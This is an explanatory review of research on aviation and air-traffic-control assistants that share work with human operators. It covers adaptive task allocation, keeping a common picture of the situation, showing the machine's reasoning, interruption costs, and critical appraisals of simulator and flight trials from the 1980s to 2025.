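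Overall, the evidence favours letting operators start the move when a request is quick, its effect lasts, and they have a few seconds to make it. The machine is better placed to start it when asking would distract the operator from something urgent, or when the operator cannot ask at all. The National Academies report cites a similar recommendation by Miller and others to mix the two approaches according to workload, competence and predictability. Plays are a practical way to do this because they specify in advance which moves the machine will start.

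### Sending the right cases to the operator

Work can also flow the other way, with the machine doing everything first and passing on the cases it handles badly. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) works out how many cases the machine should refer to a person, and which ones. In the paper's experiment, the cases were hostile or harmless objects on a simulated radar screen.

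The software estimates the probability that each object is hostile. It then compares the expected loss if it classifies the object with the expected loss if it leaves the object to the operator. In the experiment, the penalty was 8 points for calling a harmless object hostile and 12 for missing a hostile one.

Suppose the software gives one object a 50 per cent chance of being hostile. Calling it hostile has an expected cost of 0.5 × 8 = 4, and calling it harmless 0.5 × 12 = 6, so the software can do no better than 4. An operator who follows the experiment's instructions perfectly recognises 87 per cent of hostile objects and wrongly labels 4.6 per cent of harmless ones. The operator's expected cost is therefore

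0.5 × 0.046 × 8 + 0.5 × 0.13 × 12 ≈ 0.96.

Referring the object to the operator reduces the expected penalty by about 3 points. But for an object with only a 2 per cent chance of being hostile, the expected penalty is 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 points if the software handles it and about 0.39 if the operator does, mostly because of false alarms. The software should keep this object, even though the operator is more accurate overall.

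The operator's error rates rise with the number of objects to check, so each extra referral reduces the benefit of all the others. For each permitted number of referrals, the software selects the objects with the largest savings and adds those savings together. It then chooses the number with the highest total. Kaza and colleagues prove that this gives the lowest expected cost if the probabilities and error rates are right.

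They first measured how people's error rates changed with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects to classify in two minutes. They then tested the method on a new group, 14 of whom provided usable data. The software had 30 objects in each of 24 rounds. In half of the rounds it used the new method, which rarely referred more than nine objects, and in the other half it referred seven at random. The new method led to a significantly lower average cost.

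Adjusting the number of referrals may not have contributed much. In computer simulations, a simpler version that referred the best cases but always the same number of them did almost as well. This is useful for designers because a steady workload is easier on people than a changing one. However, Kaza and colleagues did not test the simpler version on people, and beating random referral is not a very demanding standard. They also did not let operators choose which objects to check.

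The error rates may also be too low, because the researchers excluded the 10 of 28 participants who had completed less than 55 per cent of the tasks. Some of these people may not have been trying, but others may have coped worst with the load. If so, software using these figures would send too many cases to an operator who was falling behind.

### What happens when the machine fails?

Most of these results describe people using automation that works correctly. More automation tends to improve performance when it works, but can worsen performance when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the bigger they are, the harder they fall."

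A result from Bailey and colleagues supports this. In the experiment with the space bar, the automatic system that participants were watching failed to correct either 35 per cent or 10 per cent of faults. Participants noticed 91 per cent of the failures in the less reliable system but only 80 per cent in the more reliable one. However, different automation took over the joystick, so this result is little evidence of how people recover when a task they have just handed over goes wrong. Parasuraman and colleagues did not test failures of their target-recognition software.

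Workload and readiness to take over can also depend on different design choices. The National Academies report cites a 2004 experiment by Kaber and Endsley in which the level of automation mainly affected situation awareness, while the share of time under automation mainly affected workload. If this holds more widely, a designer could reduce operators' workload by automating for more of the time, and keep them aware of the situation by leaving some stages of the task to them. But the report also finds that intermediate levels of automation, though better for awareness than full automation, are generally not enough to prevent out-of-the-loop problems.

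The National Academies cite experiments in which periods of manual work kept people more engaged and helped them retain their skills. The assistant therefore has a reason to hand tasks back even when the operator's workload is fine. An assistant triggered only by overload would never return a task for this purpose. Quiet periods are a good time for practice, but the operator should know that the task is coming back.

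An invented example shows why it matters whether an experiment includes failures. Suppose that over 1,000 flights, crews without an automated function make 100 minor errors, and crews with it make 50. The function fails on one of those flights. A crew used to doing the task by hand would have a 90 per cent chance of recovering, but a crew used to the automation has only 60 per cent. The automation therefore prevents 50 minor errors and adds, on average, 0.3 failures from which the crew does not recover. An experiment without failures would measure only the first of these effects. The automation is worth having unless an unrecovered failure is more than about 167 times as bad as a minor error, as it would be if the aircraft crashed.

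## How do operator and machine keep a common picture of the situation?

When a task moves between a pilot and an assistant, one of them may lack information that the other has. Two human pilots close such gaps by talking. They have to maintain what *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) calls "common ground", the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share and need for what they are doing together. The term comes from the psychologist Herbert Clark's work on conversation.

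A crew and its assistant need a shared understanding of the relevant facts, what those facts mean for the objective, the current plan, and who is doing which task. Klein and colleagues add each member's "stance", such as how tired or pressed for time they are, which an assistant can only estimate. They do not want everyone to have identical information. An assistant that had only the crew's information would have nothing to warn them about, but differences in information become dangerous when nobody notices them.

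### Two correct pictures that clash

In an invented example, a helicopter is flying towards a landing zone through a southern valley. The commander hears on the radio that fog has filled the northern valley, but does not enter this in the mission computer. Soon afterwards, the assistant receives a data-link report of a missile site that covers the southern valley. The crew are still talking and do not notice the new symbol on the map.

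| What they need to share | Crew | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Fog in the northern valley | Missile site near the southern valley |
| Meaning | The northern valley is impassable | The southern valley is too dangerous |
| Plan | Continue south | Switch to the north |
| Who does what | The assistant is watching for threats | The crew are about to accept the new route |

The assistant has information about a missile site covering the southern valley, and the pilot knows about fog in the northern one. When the assistant proposes the northern route, the pilot rejects it because of the fog and concludes that the assistant is unreliable. The assistant has no information about the fog, so it classes the rejection as a mistake and repeats its warning more urgently. Its message, "turn north", contains only its conclusion. If the message had read "missile site covers southern valley", the pilot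 would have realised that both valleys were closed and looked for a third route.

Klein and colleagues describe a real case in which two people repaired such a gap. During brain surgery, a patient's heart rate fell, and the junior anaesthetist's treatment temporarily made it too fast. His senior colleague returned, looked at the monitors and remarked on the fast heartbeat. The junior replied that this was better than a slow one. The senior colleague had read the monitors correctly, but he needed to know what had happened while he was away. An assistant's summary when it hands back a task gives the operator the same kind of information.

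A shared display does not by itself ensure a common picture of the situation. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large common display. The brigade commander telephoned one of his staff to make sure the staff member had seen it, because the display did not show who had noticed it.

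### Observable, predictable and directable

The European aviation regulator EASA points out that an assistant's picture of the situation is only a representation in software, not awareness. Engineers can still make that picture easier to compare with the crew's. According to *Ten Challenges*, to coordinate with people a machine would have to help maintain common ground, model its partners' intentions, act predictably, accept direction, show its status and intentions, and interpret its partners' signals. It would also have to negotiate goals, plan jointly, help manage attention and keep the effort of coordination low.

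Much of this list depends on observability, directability and predictability. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) says designers must build in the first two from the start. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) adds the third.

An assistant is observable if the crew can see what it is doing and what information it has. When Brand and Schulte's assistant adopts a task, it announces the task aloud and adds it to a list on the display. A pilot who is looking outside can hear the announcement, and if he misses it during a radio call, he can read the list afterward.

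Neither feature confirms that the pilot has taken in the message. Clark distinguishes between attending to a message, perceiving its content, understanding it and acting on it. An eye tracker could detect whether the pilot has looked at the list, and the assistant could repeat the announcement if he has not. An appropriate response is better evidence of understanding than a glance. If the pilot hears that the gear is down and moves on to the next checklist item, he has probably understood.

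Observability is particularly important when a machine is compensating for a growing problem. *Ten Challenges* gives the example of ice that reduces the lift on one wing. The automation corrects for the ice without showing the crew that it is doing so until it nears its limit, much as the autopilot did in the Boeing 747 near San Francisco. An alarm with a fixed threshold tends to sound too early or too late. A gauge that always shows how much more the automation can correct would let the crew follow the trend.

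An assistant is predictable if the crew can anticipate its actions well enough to plan around them. A message such as "gear down in 10 seconds" gives the pilot time to object or to prepare for the change in drag. Adaptive allocation makes the assistant harder to predict, but a designer can limit the problem by varying only the timing of its help and keeping the announcement and the list the same every time.

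An assistant is directable if the crew can change what it does. Each entry in the list of adopted tasks could have a control for stopping the task or taking it back. The crew could also set limits in advance, such as never allowing the assistant to transmit by radio in a threatened area.

Each property also applies in the other direction. The assistant has to observe the pilots and anticipate their actions, and it directs them whenever it gives a hint.

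### Coactive design

Johnson and colleagues turned the three properties into a method called coactive design. They argue that designers who assign each task to either the person or the machine overlook how much each could help with the other's part. The designer therefore lists, for every part of a task, who could do it, how reliably, and who else could support them. Each useful kind of support leads to specific requirements. For example, if a person will judge whether a robot can drive over an obstacle, the person has to see the obstacle, the robot has to prompt the person before it drives on, and the answer has to change what the robot does.

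The researchers used the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, with a delay of at least half a second. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose and attach it to a spigot.

The robot could not recognise the hose, so the operator placed a virtual hose in a three-dimensional model that they both used. When the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose no longer lined up with the real one on the screen, so the operator could see the mismatch and easily fix it by dragging the virtual hose back into place. He made 34 such corrections over five runs.

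At first the team also recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay it. This often failed because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator could not step in. The team then let the operator preview each step and pause, change, repeat or skip it. In the contest, only half of the 50 scripts ran without intervention. Eight failed at their task, but the team recovered every time.

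A virtual arm showed the operator in advance whether the robot could reach a position, and he used it for 99 per cent of his arm commands. For the remaining 1 per cent he had to control individual joints, and without that option three of the five runs would have failed. Removing a manual control because operators rarely use it could therefore be a serious mistake.

Johnson and colleagues' team came first of 26, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. This is encouraging, but a contest result cannot show how much the design method contributed compared with the team's other strengths, such as the effort it put into reliable walking. The operators also had 30 minutes for each attempt, and in the hose task they paused an average of nine times to check the next step, which a pilot on final approach could not do.

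SafeTeam Consortium's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from a European aviation project, raises two further problems with coactive design. The approach requires an expensive task analysis, and it does not allow for organisations giving operators more duties once a machine has freed some of their time. These operators may no longer be able to check the machine's steps.

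The consortium offers seven principles of its own for engineers without training in human factors. People and machines should share a goal, show each other their status and intentions, and let the human operator direct the machine. The design should also aim for shared situation awareness, a suitable mental workload, mutual trust and common ethical standards. Engineers can build a status display or an override, but they can only test whether awareness, workload and trust turn out as intended.

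The consortium's advice to trace how a new machine task affects existing human tasks is more useful in practice. One example is an assistant that predicts whether an aircraft's approach to the runway will become unstable. This function affects how the pilots monitor speed, track and descent, and what they announce to each other.

### What does an interruption cost?

An assistant often has to interrupt the crew to keep the common picture up to date, which takes their attention from other tasks. Klein and colleagues cite research on aviation accidents in which interruptions played a part. For example, pilots may miss a critical step in a checklist when a controller interrupts them to ask for information.

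Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues (2012), in *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System*, tested a wearable computer that decides when to interrupt a soldier. It estimates workload from electrical signals of the brain and heart. When the load is low, all messages arrive by radio. When it is high, unimportant messages appear as text on a handheld device, while important ones still come by radio, after a louder tone. All messages return to radio only when the load has dropped and the soldier has confirmed reading the texts, because a radio message might otherwise refer to a text he had not read.

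Eight men without military experience played platoon leaders while walking around a field. They kept count of the soldiers and civilians reported to them, sent squads forward in the right order, and solved arithmetic problems that arrived twice a minute. They received an average of 3.8 messages a minute in the quiet trials and 8.7 in the busy ones.

In the busy trials, participants with the system were significantly more accurate at counting and at choosing the right squad. They also responded to the arithmetic alerts in 3.8 seconds instead of 8.6, but with so few people this difference was not statistically significant. But they had ignored the texts, and they answered none of the questions about the wider situation correctly, compared with 30 per cent without the system. Because of recording problems, the result for these questions comes from only five people, who answered three questions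 in each trial.

The system had therefore protected the main tasks but reduced common ground. The lost information did not matter in the experiment, but Dorneich and colleagues note that a real commander listens to messages about other units partly to avoid firing on them. The scenario's designer had also set each message's priority in advance, whereas in the field a message can become important minutes after the system has set it aside.

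The loss may be avoidable. Participants answered the questions at the end of each busy trial, before they had a quiet period to catch up. In earlier work, some of the same researchers found that scheduling messages according to brain signals doubled both comprehension and situation awareness. A short summary when the workload drops might also help, since a soldier is more likely to read two sentences than a dozen old messages.

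The experiment gives little reason to prefer brain sensors to a simpler trigger, because it did not test sending all unimportant messages to the handheld device throughout the busy trials, which might have worked just as well.

### How much of its reasoning should the machine show?

The clash over the two valleys happened because the assistant displayed a route without its reason. The SafeTeam Consortium describes a model by Chen and colleagues that divides such information into three levels, based on Endsley's three parts of situation awareness. For the new route, they might look like this:

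- What the assistant is doing: "Proposing the northern valley to avoid a threat."
- Why: "Missile site covers the southern valley. No known threats in the north."
- What it expects, and how certain that is: "Arrival three minutes late. Weather report for the northern valley is two hours old."

At the second level, the pilot learns about the missile site. At the third, the pilot also learns that the assistant's weather information is out of date, and so can supply the missing information. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, similarly suggest showing the sources and calculations behind a recommendation.

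The SafeTeam Consortium cites several experiments from 2016 in which operators performed better or understood the situation better when the machine showed more of this information. Their workload stayed the same or fell, and in one experiment they took no longer to respond. In a 2018 experiment by Le Goff and colleagues, messages about what an automated system would do next made people feel more in control and more willing to accept the system. The consortium reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so a designer cannot judge from its review whether the third level is worth the space on a crowded display.

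Acceptance is also a poor measure of success, since an explanation can make a wrong proposal more convincing. Suppose an assistant makes 100 proposals, 10 of them wrong, and the crew accept them all when it gives no reasons. When it gives reasons, they reject six of the wrong proposals but also three of the right ones. Ignoring reading time, the explanations are worth having if following a wrong proposal is more than half as bad as rejecting a right one. Reading all 100 explanations at five seconds each would take more than eight minutes.

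Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as harmful as too little, and suggest showing only what a particular kind of cooperation requires. A route proposal, for example, could come with one line that gives the main reason for it and notes any missing or outdated data. The crew could open the other details when they have time.

### Settling a disagreement in the time available

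Once the crew and the assistant notice a disagreement, the best way to settle it depends on what they disagree about. If they disagree about a fact, one of them can check it. If they disagree about what a fact means, the assistant can show the limit it applied, such as the missile range it assumes. If they disagree about a goal, such as how much risk the mission justifies, more data may not help, and someone must have the final say.

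*Ten Challenges* criticises planning software that takes a set of goals and returns one complete plan, because this leaves nothing to negotiate. The planner in Honecker and Schulte's assistant allows a simple form of negotiation by treating the crew's changes as constraints. In the valley example, the commander could mark the northern valley as closed. The planner would then look for a route that avoids both the fog and the missiles, without either side having to persuade the other.

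The crew and the assistant also need to know how much time they have for discussion. Suppose the helicopter will come within range of the missiles in 60 seconds and needs 10 seconds to turn away, which leaves 50 seconds. Reading the assistant's reason takes 5 seconds and checking the missile report by radio takes 25, so the crew has time for both. If the helicopter were only 20 seconds from missile range, the crew would have 10 seconds, enough to read the reason but not to check the report.

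In that case, they can choose an action that is acceptable whichever picture is right, such as circling outside both valleys. Suppose a delay loses 10 points and flying into the range of a real missile site loses 1,000. Circling is the better choice if the report has more than a 1 per cent chance of being right. The crew only have to agree that the chance is above 1 per cent, not on exactly how reliable the report is.

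Sometimes the operator doesn't answer the machine's question. Johnson and colleagues describe a robot, developed by Terrence Fong, that sent its operator a picture of an obstacle and asked whether it could drive through. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself. This keeps the work going, but the robot then acts on a judgement it was unsure about. Stopping would be safer where possible, but a helicopter in a narrow valley may not be able to stop. The designer therefore has to choose a default action for each situation, and the crew have to know it beforehand.

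### Teammate or tool?

Many of these researchers describe the machine as a potential team member. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues write about machines that function "less like tools and more like teammates". On this view, machines are often skilled enough at the task but lack the skills to work with others. In the icing example, the automation controls the aircraft well but fails to tell the crew that it is having trouble.

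Others think the word "team" misleads designers. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack qualities people rely on in teammates, including humanlike mental models, and that designers should build robots to complement people instead. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers powerful tools that people control. He argues that the team metaphor encourages engineers to imitate people instead of using the different strengths of computers, and that it blurs responsibility, because a machine cannot answer for a bad result as a human colleague can.

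The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans suggest. *Ten Challenges* concedes that no current or foreseeable automation could fully enter into the kind of agreement people make when they work together. At best, a machine might take part as a young child or a novice does, understanding things literally and with little sense of nuance. On the other side, Shneiderman's tools can be highly automated.

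In the valley example, a designer who follows the team metaphor would build an assistant that infers why the pilot rejected the route, asks about it at a suitable moment and adjusts its goals. A designer who follows the tool metaphor would instead build a map that shows fog and missile ranges together and lets the crew try out routes and compare the results. This software would not guess at the pilot's intentions, and it would log who approved each action.

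Most of the features that helped in the robot contest would suit a system designed as either a "teammate" or a "tool". The previews, pauses and corrections worked without modeling what the operator was thinking. Dorneich and colleagues' system did estimate the user's mental state, with mixed results. Neither project compared the two approaches on the same job, so this is weak evidence about which is better.

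The tool approach works least well when the operator cannot ask for help, as with the pilot who is about to land in dust with the gear up. A tool could let the crew arm an automatic gear extension before the flight and clearly record who armed it. But, as with plays, the crew could prepare only for situations they had thought of. In any other emergency, an assistant would have to work out what the crew was trying to do.

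## What happened when complete assistants were tested with crews?

Since the mid-1980s, research groups in the United States and Europe have built several complete assistants, which combine most of the functions described so far, mostly for military aircraft. Pilots have generally liked them, but most tests relied on pilots' opinions, and few compared flying with and without the assistant.

### Two fighter programmes of the 1980s

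The Pilot's Associate, the American programme that used the plan-goal graph, began in 1986. A paper from the programme, *The Pilot's Associate*, describes a network of cooperating expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from specialists. Together, the systems assessed threats, monitored the aircraft, planned the mission, chose tactics and managed the displays. The defence research agency DARPA funded the work partly to give its new speech and knowledge-based software a demanding application.

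Lockheed built a version of the assistant for air combat, and McDonnell Douglas built one for attacks on ground targets. The companies demonstrated both in simulators, but neither flew in a fighter. A major obstacle was getting the software to keep up with air combat on the computers of the late 1980s. Demonstrations can show that the software runs and that pilots can use it. To find out whether pilots fight better with it, researchers would have to compare them with pilots who have the same sensors and weapons but no assistant.

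France started its own project, the Copilote Électronique, at about the same time. Dassault led it, and the assistant was meant for the single pilot of a fighter flying low through enemy defences. René Amalberti and François Deblon studied how French pilots prepared and flew such missions, and found that they relied heavily on the plan they had made on the ground and saved attention in the air by anticipating problems. The designers therefore wanted the assistant to build on the pilot's own plan, because a theoretically better manoeuvre is of little use if the pilot takes too long to understand it. The project got as far as demonstrations on the ground.

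### CASSY and CAMA leave the simulator

The Munich group tested its assistants in flight. CASSY, which helped airline pilots fly by instruments, flew in 1994 in ATTAS, a research aircraft of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), with safety pilots at the normal controls. The flights showed that the assistant could work outside a simulator, in real air traffic, where controllers change their instructions for reasons no test designer has planned.

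CAMA added military tasks. According to Lenz and Onken, it combined terrain data with known threats and proposed a low-level route with the best chance of survival within a few seconds. It also continuously checked whether the aircraft could still clear the ground using its full performance, and generated an escape path if necessary. Pilots could talk to it, touch its screens or use ordinary switches.

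Ten German Air Force transport pilots tried CAMA in a simulator in November 1997 and May 1998. Each flew three missions of the same kind, with a departure in busy airspace, a low-level flight past missile sites to a drop zone, and a return flight. The researchers added bad weather, crossing traffic, closed landing sites and a change of destination to make the workload realistic. Afterwards the pilots rated CAMA on scales from 1 (best) to 7. They agreed that it increased flight safety, mission efficiency and the chance of survival.

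The pilots had little time to learn the system, so it was probably easy to use. Their view of survival is weaker evidence than their view of whether a warning was clear, because three simulated missions cannot show them how many aircraft would come back from real ones. Lenz and Onken report no missions without CAMA for comparison, although a companion study analysed eye movements and recorded flight data.

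CAMA first flew in ATTAS in March 2000, again with experienced Air Force transport pilots and with both instrument and low-level sections. Only four pilots rated it in the flight tests, so one different answer would shift the share of favourable answers by 25 percentage points. The flights are better evidence that the system worked technically than that it helped the pilots.

### An army helicopter and a British fighter

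The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate came closest to deployment in a combat aircraft, with demonstration flights in a modified Apache helicopter at the end of the 1990s. Its cockpit manager, which Miller describes, also moved windows and adjusted the map's position and scale automatically. A small display showed the software's estimate of what each crew member was doing, and the crew could press it to correct a mistake. Crews can tolerate more errors in such estimates when they can correct them directly.

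*Subjective Measurement Assessment in a Full Mission Scout-Attack Helicopter Simulation* (Heers and Casper, 1998) describes a simulator test that supported the programme. Four crews flew four realistic scenarios with either a baseline or an advanced set of equipment, and rated their workload and situation awareness after each run. Unlike the CAMA trials, this test included a comparison, but between two sets of equipment. The advanced set had extra devices and longer sensor ranges, and a crew that detects the enemy earlier has more time for other tasks. The ratings could therefore differ because of the sensors, even if an assistant's reasoning contributed nothing.

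Britain's government defence research agency developed the Cognitive Cockpit for fast-jet pilots from the late 1990s. It combined body sensors, software that advised on tactics, and a program that moved tasks to the machine within authority levels the pilot had set beforehand. The researchers tested it in simulators, where they could fit a pilot with electrodes and stop the run if the software failed.

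### Why they stayed prototypes

None of these six systems entered service as a complete assistant, but the US Army reused ideas from the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate in later research on helicopters that direct unmanned aircraft.

Brand and Schulte explain that they tested their own assistant in a simulator partly because putting such a system into a real aircraft takes a great deal of time and money, and certification rules may make it impossible. Individual functions have been easier to introduce. Airliners now carry warning systems that compare the flight path with a terrain database, much as CAMA did. A certifying authority can test such a warning against a list of mountains and approaches. But a complete assistant's actions depend on the mission, the task model, the crew's recent actions and an estimate of their workload, and there are far too many combinations of these to test one by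 one.

Maintenance is probably another reason. When an air force buys a new missile or changes a procedure, engineers have to revise the task model and retest the assistant. A research group can do this for one simulator and a few kinds of mission, but an air force would have to do it for decades.

### The Munich helicopter study of 2021

Brand and Schulte's study is the most detailed account of how pilots received individual interventions. Trained military helicopter pilots flew simulated transport missions in which they also had to direct unmanned aircraft. This required the commander to follow events in several places at once, so the other pilot had to do more of the work of running the helicopter. Brand and Schulte expected this to cause overload and misdirected attention, which made the missions suitable for testing the assistant.

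The researchers went through 45 interventions with the crews in detail.

| Pilots' judgement | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| The type of help suited the situation | 93% |
| The intervention was useful | 87% |
| It put them under no time pressure | 87% |
| They felt supported | 84% |
| They clearly understood the type of help | 78% |
| It came at the right time | 78% |
| They had enough time to solve the problem | 67% |
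| It did not support them enough | 14% |
| It took away too much work | 11% |

If the pilots rated all 45 interventions for both suitability and understanding, they did not clearly understand 10 but found only 3 unsuitable, so they approved of at least 7 without clearly understanding what kind of help they were getting. Perhaps they worked out afterwards, with the researchers, what the assistant had done and then agreed with it. In flight, a pilot who doesn't know whether the machine has proposed an action or already carried it out may repeat it or leave it undone. Brand and Schulte conclude that future versions should be more transparent, for example by announcing in advance how the crew and the machine will share the tasks.

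The pilots' answers on timing also suggest that the assistant sometimes held back too long. In a third of the cases, they did not report having enough time to solve the problem. An assistant that holds back as long as possible will produce some cases like this.

### Two near misses

Brand and Schulte analyse two cases in detail, the forgotten reconnaissance task and the unfinished after-take-off checklist, both described earlier. In the first, the unscouted leg lay directly ahead of the helicopter. The commander was still busy with another unmanned aircraft's reconnaissance, and the assistant predicted that planning the missing task at the same time would overload him. The commander rated the assistant's intervention as very helpful and appropriate for a risky situation with little time.

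In the take-off case, the pilot's route led southwest and then turned sharply north, which made the departure harder. Two of the three parts of the after-take-off configuration were not yet complete when the assistant intervened. On a scale from 1 to 7, the pilot rated the intervention 6 for timing, reasonableness and fit to the situation, but 5 for the clarity of the strategy. Clarity was also rated lower than approval in the overall ratings.

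Brand and Schulte argue that only an assistant with information about the task could have corrected such errors. This is convincing, since a workload sensor alone could not have detected the open checklist.

It is harder to say how the missions would have ended without the assistant. The pilot might have completed the checklist ten seconds later, once the helicopter was climbing steadily, and the commander might have noticed the gap on the map. Brand and Schulte also report that the assistant prevented the total loss of the helicopter several times, for instance by lowering the landing gear at the last moment. The gear was certainly up, but pilots who know that an assistant is watching may check less carefully, so the assistant may have helped cause some of the errors it corrected. Telling those apart from errors that would have happened anyway would require missions flown without the assistant.

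### How far can a simulator test go?

Brand and Schulte chose not to run such a comparison. They explain that the missions require experienced military pilots with extensive training on the system, so the sample has to be small, and that events in a complex mission never repeat exactly. They therefore studied when, why and how the assistant intervened, without testing hypotheses or varying the assistant. They acknowledge that their sample is not representative. The article does not give the number of pilots.

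Pilots felt supported in 84 per cent of the 45 interventions. If the interventions were independent, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 71 to 92 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger because several interventions came from the same pilots, and a single enthusiastic pilot could account for many of the favourable answers.

Accidents would be a better measure than ratings, but they are too rare to compare in a trial. Even if crews forgot a critical task on 10 per cent of missions without an assistant and 5 per cent with one, researchers would need about 435 missions of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. That is far more than a university can ask of an air force. Researchers can reduce the number by planting the same problem in every mission, such as a failure during the approach, and measuring how quickly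 crews handle it with and without the assistant. However, the result then applies only to the planted problems.

The ratings also cover only the assistant's interventions, so they miss any case where it stayed silent while a crew forgot a task. Researchers would have to search the recordings for such cases, preferably with experts who have no stake in the result. In the Munich trials, as in most of the others, the people who built the assistant also evaluated it. Pilots who have spent a day with friendly engineers may be reluctant to rate their work poorly, and the engineers also choose which scenarios to fly.

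A simulated mission is also much more eventful than an ordinary flight. Suppose an assistant deals correctly with every real problem but makes one unnecessary intervention an hour. In a simulated mission with nine problems an hour, 90 per cent of its interventions are useful. On routine flights with one problem every ten hours, only about 9 per cent are, because it makes ten unnecessary interventions for each useful one. Pilots on routine flights would probably switch the assistant off, even though it works equally well in both cases.

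Despite these limits, a simulator is the right place for much of this work, because researchers can deliberately overload a crew, let them forget the landing gear and see what the assistant does without risking a helicopter. The Munich trials also covered a wide range of work, with interventions in 37 types of task. They are good evidence that the method can find and correct real mistakes as they happen, but they don't measure how much safer a crew would be.

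### Drafting the order or criticising it

Other Munich experiments focused on planning. Schmitt and colleagues varied how much of a mission planner's reasoning helicopter pilots could see, and reported that seeing more improved their situation awareness. Heilemann and Schulte developed an adaptive planning assistant for fighter pilots who direct unmanned aircraft, and tested it in a simulator.

Dudek (2025), in *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit*, compared two ways his assistant could help a pilot command unmanned aircraft. It could draft an order for the pilot to accept, or it could point out possible problems with an order the pilot gave and suggest alternatives. Dudek ran four simulator studies with German Air Force fighter pilots, two of the whole system and two of its parts.

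Criticism could help the pilots notice the system's own errors, probably because pilots who have already made a plan can compare the machine's suggestion with it. But criticism took longer than proposals, and whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose it errs in 5 of every 100 orders, pilots notice 60 per cent of the errors with proposals and 80 per cent with criticism, and criticism takes 4 seconds longer per order. Over 100 orders, criticism then takes 400 seconds longer and lets the pilots catch one more error. That is worthwhile if the error would send an aircraft into a missile's range, but not if it would only make a route slightly longer. Dudek also recommends choosing between the two case by case.

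The studies also tested four ways of giving orders: touching buttons on a screen, drawing gestures on it, speaking, and looking at an object while pressing a button. None was best throughout, and the choice depended so much on the situation that Dudek recommends offering several. Comparisons like these, within one system, give designers more usable advice than a rating of the whole system.

### CODA and the air traffic controllers

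The European CODA project, mentioned earlier for its monitoring of controllers' mental states, ran from 2023 to 2026 and designed an assistant for controllers who guide aircraft between airports. When the assistant predicts a problem, it proposes handing some of the work to other software. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes three modes. In the first, the assistant only informs the controller. In the second, it requests approval. In the third and strongest, it starts by itself, but the controller can veto it.

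The designers excluded anything that directly keeps aircraft apart, so that authority would not gradually shift to the machine and controllers would not lose their skill at monitoring traffic. They also combined the controller's measured state with traffic and task load, because a policy that reacts to a single signal may switch back and forth unexpectedly.

*Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports the final test, held in Madrid in March 2025. Four controllers worked with realistic traffic in a simulator and spoke by radio to people playing the pilots. Traffic rose steadily in one scenario, fell in another and had two sharp peaks in the third. For technical reasons, the prototype could only allocate whole flights. At the lower level of autonomy, the controller had to approve each transfer. At the higher level, the software assigned flights automatically and the controller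 could take them back. A yellow circle marked the flights the software was handling.

The controllers were more vigilant, had better situation awareness, and were less stressed and fatigued. Their mental workload did not change significantly. Bonelli attributes this to the time they needed to learn the system and to having to monitor the aircraft that the software was managing.

An invented example shows how monitoring can use up most of the benefit. Suppose a controller has 12 flights, each taking 6 per cent of his capacity, for a total of 72 per cent. He hands over four. The other eight take 48 per cent, but watching each of the four still takes 4 per cent, and dealing with the assistant takes 5. The total is 48 + 16 + 5 = 69 per cent, so handing over a third of the traffic has saved only 3 percentage points. As long as the controller remains solely responsible for keeping aircraft apart,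 he has good reason to keep watching. Practice may reduce the effort of dealing with the assistant, but it won't remove the need to watch.

The project's own accounts differ on this result. A summary on CODA's website lists workload among the improvements, along with stress and fatigue. Both accounts could be accurate if workload fell too little to be statistically significant, and with four controllers almost any drop would be too small. If each controller provides one comparison, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all four will improve even if the assistant has no effect. The usual threshold is 1 in 20, so improvement in all four would still not be significant. The same caution applies to the improvements in stress and fatigue.

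Unlike most earlier tests, this one also measured outcomes. Bonelli reports measurably fewer conflicts between aircraft during peak traffic and a slight gain in efficiency, but no measurable change in cost efficiency or in the number of aircraft handled. He still expects that CODA will probably allow more capacity. Veyrié and colleagues are more careful, calling the results of the crew tests preliminary and writing that their paper claims no demonstrated gain in capacity.

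The forecasts that trigger the help agreed reasonably well with expectations for workload and fatigue, but those for stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little over time. According to Bonelli, brain signals gave reliable real-time measures of all four states. An assistant that can measure stress but not forecast it can respond only once the controller is stressed.

CODA is also only part of a complete assistant, because it decides when to hand work over and other software has to do that work. CODA's *Operational services and environment description (OSED)* (2024) assumes that reliable software will exist for this, and leaves its exact effect on performance to later research. A controller who had to correct the software's mistakes might have found the same allocation a burden.

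### Trials since 2025

Crews have tested several other assistants since 2025. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* reports that in May 2025 four test pilots tried a digital co-pilot on four flights in a four-seat light aircraft near Gorizia, Italy, and simulated emergencies in the air. The project, DARWIN, is intended to reduce workload, particularly on future flights with a smaller crew or a single pilot.

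CASSY and CAMA only had to be better than no assistant, because the crew stayed the same size. An assistant meant to replace the second pilot should be compared with a human colleague, who can also notice an odd smell or take over when the captain collapses. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) also names smaller crews as a possible result of the assistants it reviews. A test pilot's favourable opinion after one flight is weak evidence for reducing the crew.

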